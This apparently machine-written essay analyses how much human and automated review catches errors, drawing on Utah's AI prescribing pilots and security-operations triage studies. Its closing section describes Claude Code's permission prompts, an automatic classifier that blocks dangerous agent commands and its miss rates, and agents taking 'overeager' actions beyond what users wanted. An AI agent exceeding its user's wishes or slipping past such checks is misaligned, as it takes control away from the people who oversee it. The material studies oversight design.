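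The team should draw these cases at random. If it met the 60% cap by sending the analyst the 100 alerts nearest the threshold, it could miss attackers who had learned to imitate the safest-looking alerts. In a random draw, every low-risk alert has the same chance of selection, so the analyst's findings are a fair guide to the whole group. While the risk is 1%, an analyst who misses 17% of attacks would find four or more among the 100 alerts on only about one day in a hundred. If the risk rose to 8%, the analyst would find that many on about nine days in ten.

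Random audits can be much smaller than the 60% cap makes them. Checking 20 low-risk alerts a day would cost about 83 instead of 417, but it would take five days to produce the 100 reviews that the cap produces in one. If the team switches to reviewing everything as soon as those 100 reviews reveal a risk of 8%, the four-day delay adds about 4,600 to the cost of each episode of drift. The larger audit would be worth its extra daily cost only if such drift set in more often than about once every two weeks.

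### How much a clean record proves

A system may still make errors even if an audit finds none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent, randomly chosen cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 250 reviews that find no errors, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.2% at 95% confidence, and after 1,000 it is about 0.3%. The actual rate may be far lower.

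The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer misses 46% of them, 250 clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of about 2.2%. The rule also gives only an average over the sampled cases, which could hide a high error rate on a rare type of case.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is using rollout stages to decide when software may renew prescriptions alone. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from licensing rules while the company tests a product. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, and the service became public in January 2026.

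Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of a medicine they already take. The software compares the label with a national prescription record, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and then decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and it is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

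Accounts of the first stage differ. The law firm Dinsmore, in Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes physicians checking the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), settles the matter: the number refers to patients, and it applies to the pilot as a whole. The stages are:

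1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The first stage is co-pilot mode, and auto-action mode begins with the second.

The contract lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so a rule of 250 reviews per class would have required 2,250 advance reviews. Under the other account, with 250 patients in total, physicians might see some drugs once or not at all before the software begins to renew them alone.

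The third stage could also provide weaker evidence than the first. If the service handled 1,000 renewals a month and physicians checked 5% of them without finding an error, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%. That figure holds only if the sample is random. The contract calls for a "structured" sample, although state officials have since described it as random.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months after the launch, reported that the pilot was still in its first stage. That stage covers only 250 patients, so either few people had used the service or the state had continued full review beyond the contract's minimum. The contract's original term ended in October 2026 and could be extended once, by up to 12 months.

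### What the agreement figures measure

Utah published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them as percentages, without the number of cases. Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and passed 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 66 of the 72, and wanted more information before deciding on the rest. They considered about 9 of the 28 referrals (31%) too cautious.

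A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This suggests that physicians often disagree with one another, so the software is not always wrong when a physician disagrees with it. But the second check could only raise the agreement figure, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had approved, some of which may have been inappropriate.

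The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software's questions missed a new illness, the physician might never learn of it, and the physician's decision would match the software's. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

Doctronic's contract lists physician agreement among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark. Utah does set one for a second company, Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires over 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and over 99% on the next 1,000, followed by monthly random samples. This is close to an error budget, allowing at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If Legion's rule counted disagreements in the same way, Doctronic would have failed it at either 91% or 97% agreement. Even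 four disagreements in 250 are compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

### The medical board's objection

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it was running. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who don't get one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

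The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was reviewing every renewal in the first stage and that Doctronic would have to demonstrate safety before moving to the next. They also said that the software must ask about the matters the board had listed.

The first part of this reply covers only the first stage. After that, the dispute is over whether a questionnaire can replace a clinician's reassessment, and high agreement among physicians who rely on the questionnaire's answers cannot settle it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that a full health record may contain recent laboratory results and new diagnoses that the prescription record lacks, and that these matter most for chronic illnesses, which the pilot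 covers. The office also noted that pharmacists, telehealth services and busy clinics often renew prescriptions on similarly limited information. It recommended encouraging patients to share their records or see a clinician by video, but not requiring either.

The state relied on caps by type of case for the drugs that worried it most. From the start, the list excluded controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and others of its kind. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, it proposed asking patients about bleeding and recent surgery before every renewal. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days, regardless of the software's confidence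 level. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by July the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat.

Caps like these also help when someone tries to trick the software. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate attack, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. A separate block on controlled substances should prevent a successful attack from producing an opioid prescription. After about three months, the office knew of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. But without the number of cases, we can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the error rate from that record.

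### Nolla's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah allowed software to issue a patient's first prescription, not only renewals. Nolla Health's system assesses acne and can choose from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the pilot has three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* confirmed that the service was already prescribing for some patients. The pilot's exemption lasts 12 months from the day the service opened, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

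If Nolla's software made no errors with its first 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, compared with 1.2% for Doctronic's 250. Nolla's software also has a harder task, because it has no earlier doctor's prescription to rely on. But a mistake with an acne cream usually does less harm than a mistake with a blood thinner, and the short list of treatments limits the damage the software can do. So a smaller first stage can be reasonable, even though it gives weaker evidence of accuracy.

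### An error budget of zero

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese technology company Baidu and East China Normal University, describes a language-model agent that must pass a test on past cases before it may take over alerts. The agent triages alerts by following written instructions. The method takes 100 past alerts of one type, with the analysts' decisions, and repeatedly rewrites the instructions so that the agent can close more of the harmless ones. A version of the instructions passes only if the agent misses no threats among those 100 alerts (a recall of 1). If no version passes, people continue to triage all the alerts.

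Chen and colleagues then tested the instructions on 150 later alerts of each of four types. Recall stayed at 1 for three types but fell to 0.807 for the fourth, alerts about processes running on computers. The agent missed about 12 of 60 threats of that type, and roughly one in seven of the alerts it closed was a threat. Chen and colleagues treated the analysts' decisions as correct, so the test could not reveal threats that the analysts had missed.

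A perfect score on so few threats is weak evidence that the agent will catch future ones. Two of the sets of past alerts contained only eight or nine threats, and even in a fresh random sample, catching all eight would be compatible with missing up to 31% of future threats. The set for the type that failed had 40 threats, which would give a limit of about 7%, but the agent later missed 19%. The calculation does not strictly apply, because REFINE rewrites the instructions until they fit the same alerts it uses for the test. The later alerts may also have differed in kind.

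When the instructions fitted the later alerts badly, the agent sometimes became more cautious instead of missing threats. On alerts about stolen login credentials, it closed about 90% of the harmless ones in the original set but only about 47% of the later ones, and still escalated every threat. This wastes analysts' time but is safer than missing threats. Analysts also check a sample of closed alerts after deployment, and a single missed threat triggers another rewrite of the instructions.

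### When reviewers run out of time

Every cap gives people more work. The 60% cap raises the analysts' load from 300 alerts a day to 400. If they can review only 300, the backlog grows by 100 a day, and after ten days 1,000 alerts are waiting, more than three days' work. An attack may succeed before anyone opens the alert about it, so a late review can be no more useful than no review.

Random audits also cause a larger net loss when analysts have limited time. Suppose they can review only 200 alerts a day. Auditing an alert with a 1% risk then means skipping one with a 15% risk, whose review would have prevented an expected loss of about 12.5. The audit prevents an expected loss of less than 1, so the net loss is about 11.6, nearly three times the 4.2 lost when analysts have time to spare.

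Saketos and colleagues account for this in the threshold by adding the extra waiting that a deferred case causes for later ones to the penalty for reviewing it. If the penalty were 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for deferring with no backlog, the system would defer any answer with less than a 95% chance of being correct. If a long queue raised the penalty for deferring to 20, it would defer only answers below 80%. In tests with small language models on mathematics and medical questions, taking the queue into account mattered only when experts were too slow to clear each question before the next arrived. They assume that experts are always right.

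According to Saketos and colleagues, an earlier model by Lykouris and Weng deals with a harder version of the problem. In that version, the system learns to classify cases from completed reviews while it also controls which cases enter the queue and the order in which people review them.

In security work, if the threshold for automation loosens as the queue grows, an attacker could flood the analysts with harmless alerts until the system closes more alerts by itself. A cap on the automated share would prevent this by continuing to send a fixed proportion of alerts to people, but the queue would then grow even faster. Reserving some of the analysts' time for the most dangerous types of alert avoids both problems for those alerts, but leaves less time for all the others.

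Reviewing every alarm can cause attacks to be missed, even when analysts have unlimited time. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated a system that acts automatically on every alarm unless an analyst reviews it first. The simulated analyst confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. Raising the share of alarms reviewed from 12% to 100% cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also cut the share of attacks detected from 97.1% to 88.5%. For 10,000 events, 2% of them attacks as in the simulation, that increase in review would avoid about 1,170 false alarms and miss about 17 more attacks.

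The result depends on what happens to the alerts that nobody reviews. In this simulation the system treats them as attacks, so a reviewer can only remove alarms and will sometimes remove a real one. In the queue of 1,000 alerts the system closes any that go unreviewed, so review can only add detections. The numbers are also illustrative, and the model assumes that automatic responses always work.

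Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share of alarms to review is between none and all. Their equations do not support this if each kind of error has a fixed weight. The simulated analysts review a random selection of alarms, so detection and false alarms both change linearly with the share reviewed, and the best choice would be to review none or all. An intermediate share can be best when the software picks out the alerts most worth reviewing, as it does in the queue of 1,000.

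## Does machine assistance shorten analysts' handling time?

In the cost formula, a review costs the same whether or not the analyst has a recommendation. If recommendations make reviews quicker, that cost falls and more alerts become worth reviewing. The most detailed test in security work is Bono's trial of Microsoft's phishing triage agent, the source of the 17% and 46% miss rates in the earlier examples. Analysts who had the agent's advice spent slightly less time on a full queue, but the difference may be due to chance, and the large time savings came from leaving emails unread.

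### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to classify 25 reported emails as malicious or not. For every email, they could open screenshots, attachments and a list of links. They could not change an answer later. Pay ranged from $35 to $85 for a good-faith effort and depended on both speed and accuracy. Analysts earned four times as many points for correctly identifying a malicious email as for correctly identifying a harmless one.

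Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The advised group (56) saw the emails that the software considered malicious first, and could read its verdict and a short explanation for every email.
- The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the advised group, but without the verdicts and without knowing that software had arranged them.

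The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The software classified all 93 correctly, so Bono reversed some verdicts to create errors and attached plausible explanations. Each queue contained one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. The other 23 verdicts, on four malicious and 19 harmless emails, were right. This gave the software a precision and recall of 80% each. Bono told the advised group that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were correct.

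Bono's main result is that advised analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. That figure assumes that analysts read only the emails the software flags as malicious, as they do with Microsoft's product. In the trial, analysts read all 25 emails, and Bono calculated the figure afterwards by combining their answers on the flagged emails with the software's verdicts on the rest. When 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst without the software has to open eight or nine to come across one attack, while an analyst who sees only correct alarms has to open one. Bono attributes 79–84% of the gain (78–87% in the accompanying table) to leaving the "harmless" emails unread, and the rest to the verdicts and explanations.

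The 6.5 figure also assumes no software errors. The software caught all 11 attacks in the sample, but a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to 24%, and Bono reports that Microsoft measured close to 80% precision and recall on larger samples. With that accuracy and the same base rate, the gain falls to 5.0 times. Under assumptions Bono calls pessimistic (80% accuracy and 20% of emails malicious), it is 3.1 times.

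The time for the whole queue is a better measure of the effect of advice. It was 50.5 for the advised group and 56.9 for the control group, a reduction of 11% that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.47). Advised analysts spent longer on each malicious email (2.8 compared with 1.9), a statistically significant difference. They spent less time on each harmless one (1.8 compared with 2.4), but that difference was not statistically significant.

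Bono's table labels all these times as seconds per email, but they make sense only as minutes, because nobody can open a folder of evidence and judge an email in two seconds. The small numbers are then minutes per email, and the large ones are minutes per queue. Five malicious emails at 2.8 minutes each and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 minutes each take 50 minutes in total.

The effect of advice on speed is very uncertain in a trial this small. Based on a calculation from the p-value, the result is compatible with advice shortening the time per queue by about 24 minutes or lengthening it by about 11.

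### Wrong verdicts and unread emails

Advice changed the analysts' mistakes much more than it changed their speed:

| Software's verdict | Analysts' mistake | Advised | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Called the email harmless | 12% | 18% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | Called the email malicious | 14% | 35% |
| "Harmless", wrong | Called the email harmless | 46% | 17% |

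The gap between 46% and 17% for wrong "harmless" verdicts is strong evidence of automation bias, because random assignment rules out harder emails as the explanation.

Bono found no such effect for "malicious" verdicts and concluded that analysts were not rubber-stamping them. The extra time analysts spent on malicious emails supports this. But each analyst saw only one harmless email wrongly labeled "malicious", so the six-point difference is compatible with a true increase of up to about 25 percentage points.

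The two groups missed almost the same share of the five malicious emails in each queue, 19% with advice and 18% without. Advice helped analysts catch the four attacks that the software had caught, but made them more likely to miss the one it had missed. The clearest benefit of advice was fewer false alarms. Analysts with advice classified about 21 of the 25 emails correctly, compared with about 17 for the control group. Accepting every software verdict would have resulted in 23 correct classifications.

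Bono argues from these results that people should not review the emails the software marks harmless. Reviewing them takes a lot of time, and it adds little protection because analysts tend to agree with the software. But analysts who had the software's advice still caught 54% of the attacks it marked harmless.

If 120 of 1,000 reported emails are malicious, software with 80% precision and recall would flag 120 emails and mark the other 880 harmless, including 24 attacks. Advised analysts would take about 1,580 minutes to read those 880. They would catch 13 of the attacks and wrongly escalate about 120 harmless emails. That is about two hours of reading and nine false alarms for each extra attack caught, compared with about four minutes per attack among the flagged emails. Bono's advice makes sense if a missed attack does less damage than the false alarms and the loss of two hours of an analyst's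 time. A company that could lose its payroll to one stolen password might reasonably decide otherwise, or read a random sample of the emails marked harmless.

The planted errors may make review look more useful than it is. Bono created them from attacks the software had recognised. The attacks it actually misses are probably more convincing, and people may miss more of them too.

Bono also concludes that the productivity gains imply "no protection costs", which is a generous reading of an uncertain result. When the software was 80% accurate and analysts left the emails it labelled harmless unread, analysts and software together caught 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, the gap was four percentage points and not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of 15 points. Bono works for Microsoft,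 which was testing its own product, and the conclusion favours the way that product already works.

### Splitting the saving for 1,000 alerts

The control group's 56.9 minutes for 25 emails is about 2.28 minutes each, and the advised group's 50.5 is 2.02. If every alert in the queue of 1,000 took that long, the two sources of savings would compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Analysts' time |
|---|---|
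| Analysts review all 1,000 without advice | 2,276 minutes |
| Analysts review all 1,000 with advice | 2,020 minutes |
| Software closes 700, analysts review 300 without advice | 683 minutes |
| Software closes 700, analysts review 300 with advice | 606 minutes |

Advice alone saves 256 minutes, and closing alerts automatically saves 1,593 minutes on its own. Once the software has closed 700 alerts, advice on the remaining 300 saves only 77 more minutes.

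The table probably overstates the time saved by automatic closing, because the alerts left for analysts are likely to take longer than average. The software closes the most ordinary-looking alerts, which an analyst might also dismiss at a glance. Many of the remaining alerts are what *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* calls benign triggers, where a detection rule has correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. An analyst can dismiss these only after checking the local circumstances.

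Suppose the 700 alerts would have taken 1.5 minutes each. The other 300 must take about 4.1 minutes each to keep the total at 2,276 minutes. Closing the 700 saves 1,050 minutes, or 46% of the analysts' time instead of 70%. The average time per reviewed alert rises from 2.3 minutes to 4.1, although nobody is working more slowly. A manager who tracked only that average would think the software had slowed the analysts down.

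Phishing emails may vary less. If we apply the trial's separate times for malicious and harmless emails, advised analysts would need 633 minutes for the remaining 300 alerts, 93 of which are attacks, only slightly more than the 606 minutes in the table.

### Two million alerts closed at Sophos

Sophos, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks, has used a system that closes some alerts automatically. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the system, which learns from what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month. It estimates the probability that an analyst would open an investigation, and closes the alert if that probability is below a threshold. Over six months it closed about 1.9 million of about 3.1 million alerts (61%).

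To check for mistakes, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts the system would have closed, drawn from every category. Turcotte and colleagues used this sample to estimate a miss rate of 1.36%. They found that in all but two of the misses, the same security event also set off another alert that the system passed to an analyst, and they traced those two to alerts that analysts had mislabelled. A system that learns from analysts will also learn their errors, and analysts who audit it can overlook the same errors.

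Closing 61% of alerts saves 61% of analysts' time only if those alerts would have taken as long, on average, as the rest. Turcotte and colleagues report that the time from an alert's arrival to an analyst's label ranges from about one minute at the 5th percentile to 16 at the 95th. In the extreme case where every closed alert would have taken one minute and every remaining one took 16, the system would save only 9% of the time. The true saving is likely to be much larger, but it can't be calculated from the alert count alone. Turcotte and colleagues also say that customers now hear about threats noticeably sooner, but they give no figure.

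### Live operations at Microsoft's customers

Microsoft employees have also studied working security teams that adopted Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents, suggests responses and writes database queries. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted it with 88 similar ones that did not. They measured the change in incident resolution time among the adopters and subtracted the change among the others over the same period.

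From the third month after adoption, adopters resolved incidents 30% faster than this comparison predicted, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). They were 3% slower in the first month and 13% faster in the second, but both differences could have been due to chance. The delay may mean that teams need time to learn the tool. But organisations chose whether to adopt it, and as Bono, Grana and Xu point out, a team that gets money for a new assistant may also get more analysts.

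This study measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident until someone marked it resolved, excluding incidents that took more than 12 hours. That time included breaks, other work and waiting for a colleague, so it could fall even if handling time stayed the same, for example because a larger team left fewer incidents half finished.

A later study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), examined 262,718 alerts about possible leaks of protected information. Some alerts are false alarms. In one of the study's examples, a rule against sharing addresses might flag an email about Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*. After adopting the assistant, organisations classified genuine alerts 18% faster through the web portal, which people normally use. The time taken to classify false alarms did not change significantly.

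This result is disappointing for teams that want help with false alarms. Bono, Grana and colleagues suggest that understanding one false alarm often explains many others, for instance when the same badly written rule triggers them all, so the later ones already take little time. They call this an unproven conjecture. They measured time from when the system raised the alert, so their figures include the wait for an analyst to become free.

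The same study checked whether teams were working faster at the expense of accuracy. Adopters were 68% less likely to reopen an incident they had marked as resolved, which suggests their first decisions had improved. That estimate excludes organisations that reopened more than 80% of their incidents. When Bono, Grana and colleagues included them, the reduction was 19% and no longer statistically significant.

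Microsoft found a similar time saving in a randomized experiment. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024) reports that administrators with the assistant finished assigned tasks 30% faster on average and were 35% more accurate. The tasks included working out how policy settings would affect users and security, which is largely a matter of finding and explaining information. An assistant may save more time on such work than on judging whether an email is an attack. The phishing trial's results are also consistent with a saving of the same size, since 30% of the control group's time is about 17 minutes, well within the trial's range of uncertainty.

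### The time it takes to check

Advice saves time only if checking it takes less time than doing the work without it. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) measured this for the summaries that Google's analysts must write of every incident they close. Fifteen analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and others by editing a draft from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that is now old.

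Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 to write from scratch, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.21). They reported that 33 of the 75 drafts needed more than a little factual correction. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 36 drafts and harder for 13. One analyst said the drafts worked very well when the facts were right, but that checking and repairing an invented account took longer than writing a new one. The times included reading about an unfamiliar incident. In normal work, an analyst who had just investigated the incident could skip that step and would probably spot errors sooner, so the percentage of time saved might be larger.

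Researchers at the University of South Florida tested an assistant that takes on more of the investigation. Two of them worked as junior analysts in a university's security team and built an agent that searches logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device involved and drafts a report. The researchers then handled eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*).

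The researchers report a saving of about 40%, but their listed times total 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, which is 36% less. The order of the attempts made a large difference, because a ticket is easier the second time. The agent appeared to save 56% when the researchers worked by hand first, but only 4% when they used the agent first. First attempts alone, which avoid this problem, averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 with the agent, a saving of 37%, but with only four tickets on each side. The researchers were also timing their own use of a tool they had built.

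They later gave the agent to experienced analysts on the same team. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied 108 tickets from April to July 2026. Three analysts handled 100 of these, and the researchers compared their times with what each had estimated for working by hand:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Own estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
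| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of ticket |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex |

Banstola, Irving and colleagues estimate the saving at 30–50%, based partly on the analysts' own impressions. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger. But the analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and nobody timed comparable tickets without it. Analyst A5's median time is more than twice A5's own estimate for a routine ticket, so the figures show a saving only if most of A5's tickets were complex.

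Analysts used the agent for almost no tickets in the first four weeks of the study, even though its information was correct. It reported its findings as text, and analysts could not tell a real search result from an invented one without repeating the search, which one analyst insisted on doing. The researchers then made the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted, which the language model could not produce itself. The screenshots let analysts confirm a finding at a glance, and they could paste the images straight into their reports. In the last four weeks, analysts used the agent for 48% of tickets.

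Screenshots can't expose every error. In one report, the model named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from. Since no independent analyst re-examined the tickets, the study can't separate time saved by faster checking from time saved by less checking, which is no real saving if it lets attacks through. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of 25 people who work in security operations.

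*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from discussions among practitioners about language models in security work. Most comments on efficiency were favourable, but 10 posts described the extra work of verifying the models' output. One senior analyst claimed that a model had cut the average time to triage an alert from about 45 minutes to less than two minutes. If that is accurate, a person has little time to check the model's evidence.

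Analysts can also spend the time they save on the same case. Analyst A2 said the agent "makes time for going more in depth on the ticket", and in Bono's study, analysts who received advice similarly spent longer on malicious emails. Handling time then changes little, and any benefit has to come from better decisions.

### When the software is always unsure

A cautious system can catch every attack and still save analysts almost no time. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, 2026) tested four small language models on an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour". The models had to examine half an hour of web server logs and classify the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain. They were tested on two sets of logs, only one of which contained an attack.

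According to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, none of the models identified the attack when given only a summary of the logs. When they could run searches and follow a fixed procedure, they identified it in 93% of runs on average. GPT-5-mini did so in every run, but it also labelled every benign case uncertain, so a person would have had to review every false alarm. Eilertsen and colleagues consider this better than missing attacks. Their test covered a single attack, and larger or newer models might give definite verdicts more often.

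In the queue of 1,000 alerts, a model that behaved like this would send analysts all 900 harmless alerts along with the 100 attacks. If its advice helped as much as it did in Bono's trial, analysts would need 2,020 minutes, compared with 606 when the software closes 700 alerts.

Some of this uncertainty comes from missing local knowledge, which a team can supply. The agent at the university marked 40 of the 108 tickets as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection rule, which flags a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such connections on their own devices, but the agent had no tool that provided this information.

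## How often do reviewers accept a wrong recommendation?

Published figures for how often people accept a wrong recommendation range from about 7% to 86%. Some of that variation comes from how careful the reviewers were, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what the participants expected.

### Planted errors and comparison groups

Some of the planted errors that people accept are mistakes they would have made without the advice. In the phishing trial, participants accepted 46% of the wrong "harmless" verdicts, but the control group's error rate was 17%, so the advice accounts for about 29 percentage points.

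A study with no group of reviewers working without advice can mislead a manager about where wrong advice does the most harm. Suppose reviewers accept 50% of wrong recommendations on hard cases and 20% on easy ones, while unaided reviewers get 45% of the hard cases and 2% of the easy ones wrong. Wrong advice then adds 18 percentage points of error on the easy cases and 5 on the hard ones, but the acceptance rates alone would suggest that it does more harm on the hard ones.

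Asking for an answer before showing the advice allows a finer count. When the advice is wrong and there are only two possible answers, four things can happen:

| First answer | Final answer | Effect of the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The person resisted it |
| Right | Wrong | It overturned a right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | It left a mistake in place |
| Wrong | Right | The person corrected the mistake despite it |

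Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, applied such measures to about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. Agreement with the software reached 81%, but the software's influence on the quality of decisions varied widely between medical tasks.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and lay people deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. Most reviewers at work see the recommendation first, so experiments that ask participants for their own answer before showing it may understate how often those reviewers accept wrong advice.

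### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was designed to ask its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are safe, so these high rates are weak evidence that many people approve out of habit, which is how Anthropic interprets them. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but people can reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach.

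Anthropic also planted an error in a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers, run in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check, a classifier that judges each action before the agent carries it out, and the check blocked 937 (89%).

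Anthropic reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in a full table:

| | Tester approved | Tester refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 800 | 137 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 110 | 6 | 116 |
| Total | 910 | 143 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, about 5%. If people like these had reviewed everything the check let through, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

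Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because testers who approve everything at a glance may reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. The check's performance did not change with session length.

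In auto mode, the check replaces the permission prompts. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, so a person takes control when either the agent or the check has gone wrong. A user who knows why the prompts have returned might read them more carefully than the testers did, but the experiment did not test this.

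### A million permission prompts

Suppose an organisation's coding agents ask permission to run 1,000 dangerous commands. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, people would let 864 of them through, compared with 110 for the automatic check.

Any reviewer can catch more threats by blocking more commands, so a fair comparison must also count the safe commands each reviewer blocks. The August article doesn't give that figure. In March, Anthropic reported that the check had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, which BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* describes as internal requests. If that rate still holds, the check would block about 4,000 of the 999,000 safe commands, or more than four safe commands for every dangerous one it stops. Users, who reject 3% of prompts, would reject about 30,000 safe commands, though many of those refusals would be for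 reasons unrelated to safety.

The August article also says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 safe actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the check stops many real threats at Gusto or none.

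The check may also miss more than 11% of the dangerous commands that agents produce in practice. In the March tests, it missed 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, which were real cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted. At that rate, 170 of the 1,000 dangerous commands would get through. Because the sample was small, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, though even 30% would be far below the testers' 86%. Anthropic has changed the check since those tests.

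The bigger uncertainty is whether ordinary users are as careless as the testers. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful, but they also knew someone was judging their work. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it made auto mode the default on several plans a week after publishing the results. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

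Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto mode percentage will be lower even if auto mode is no safer.

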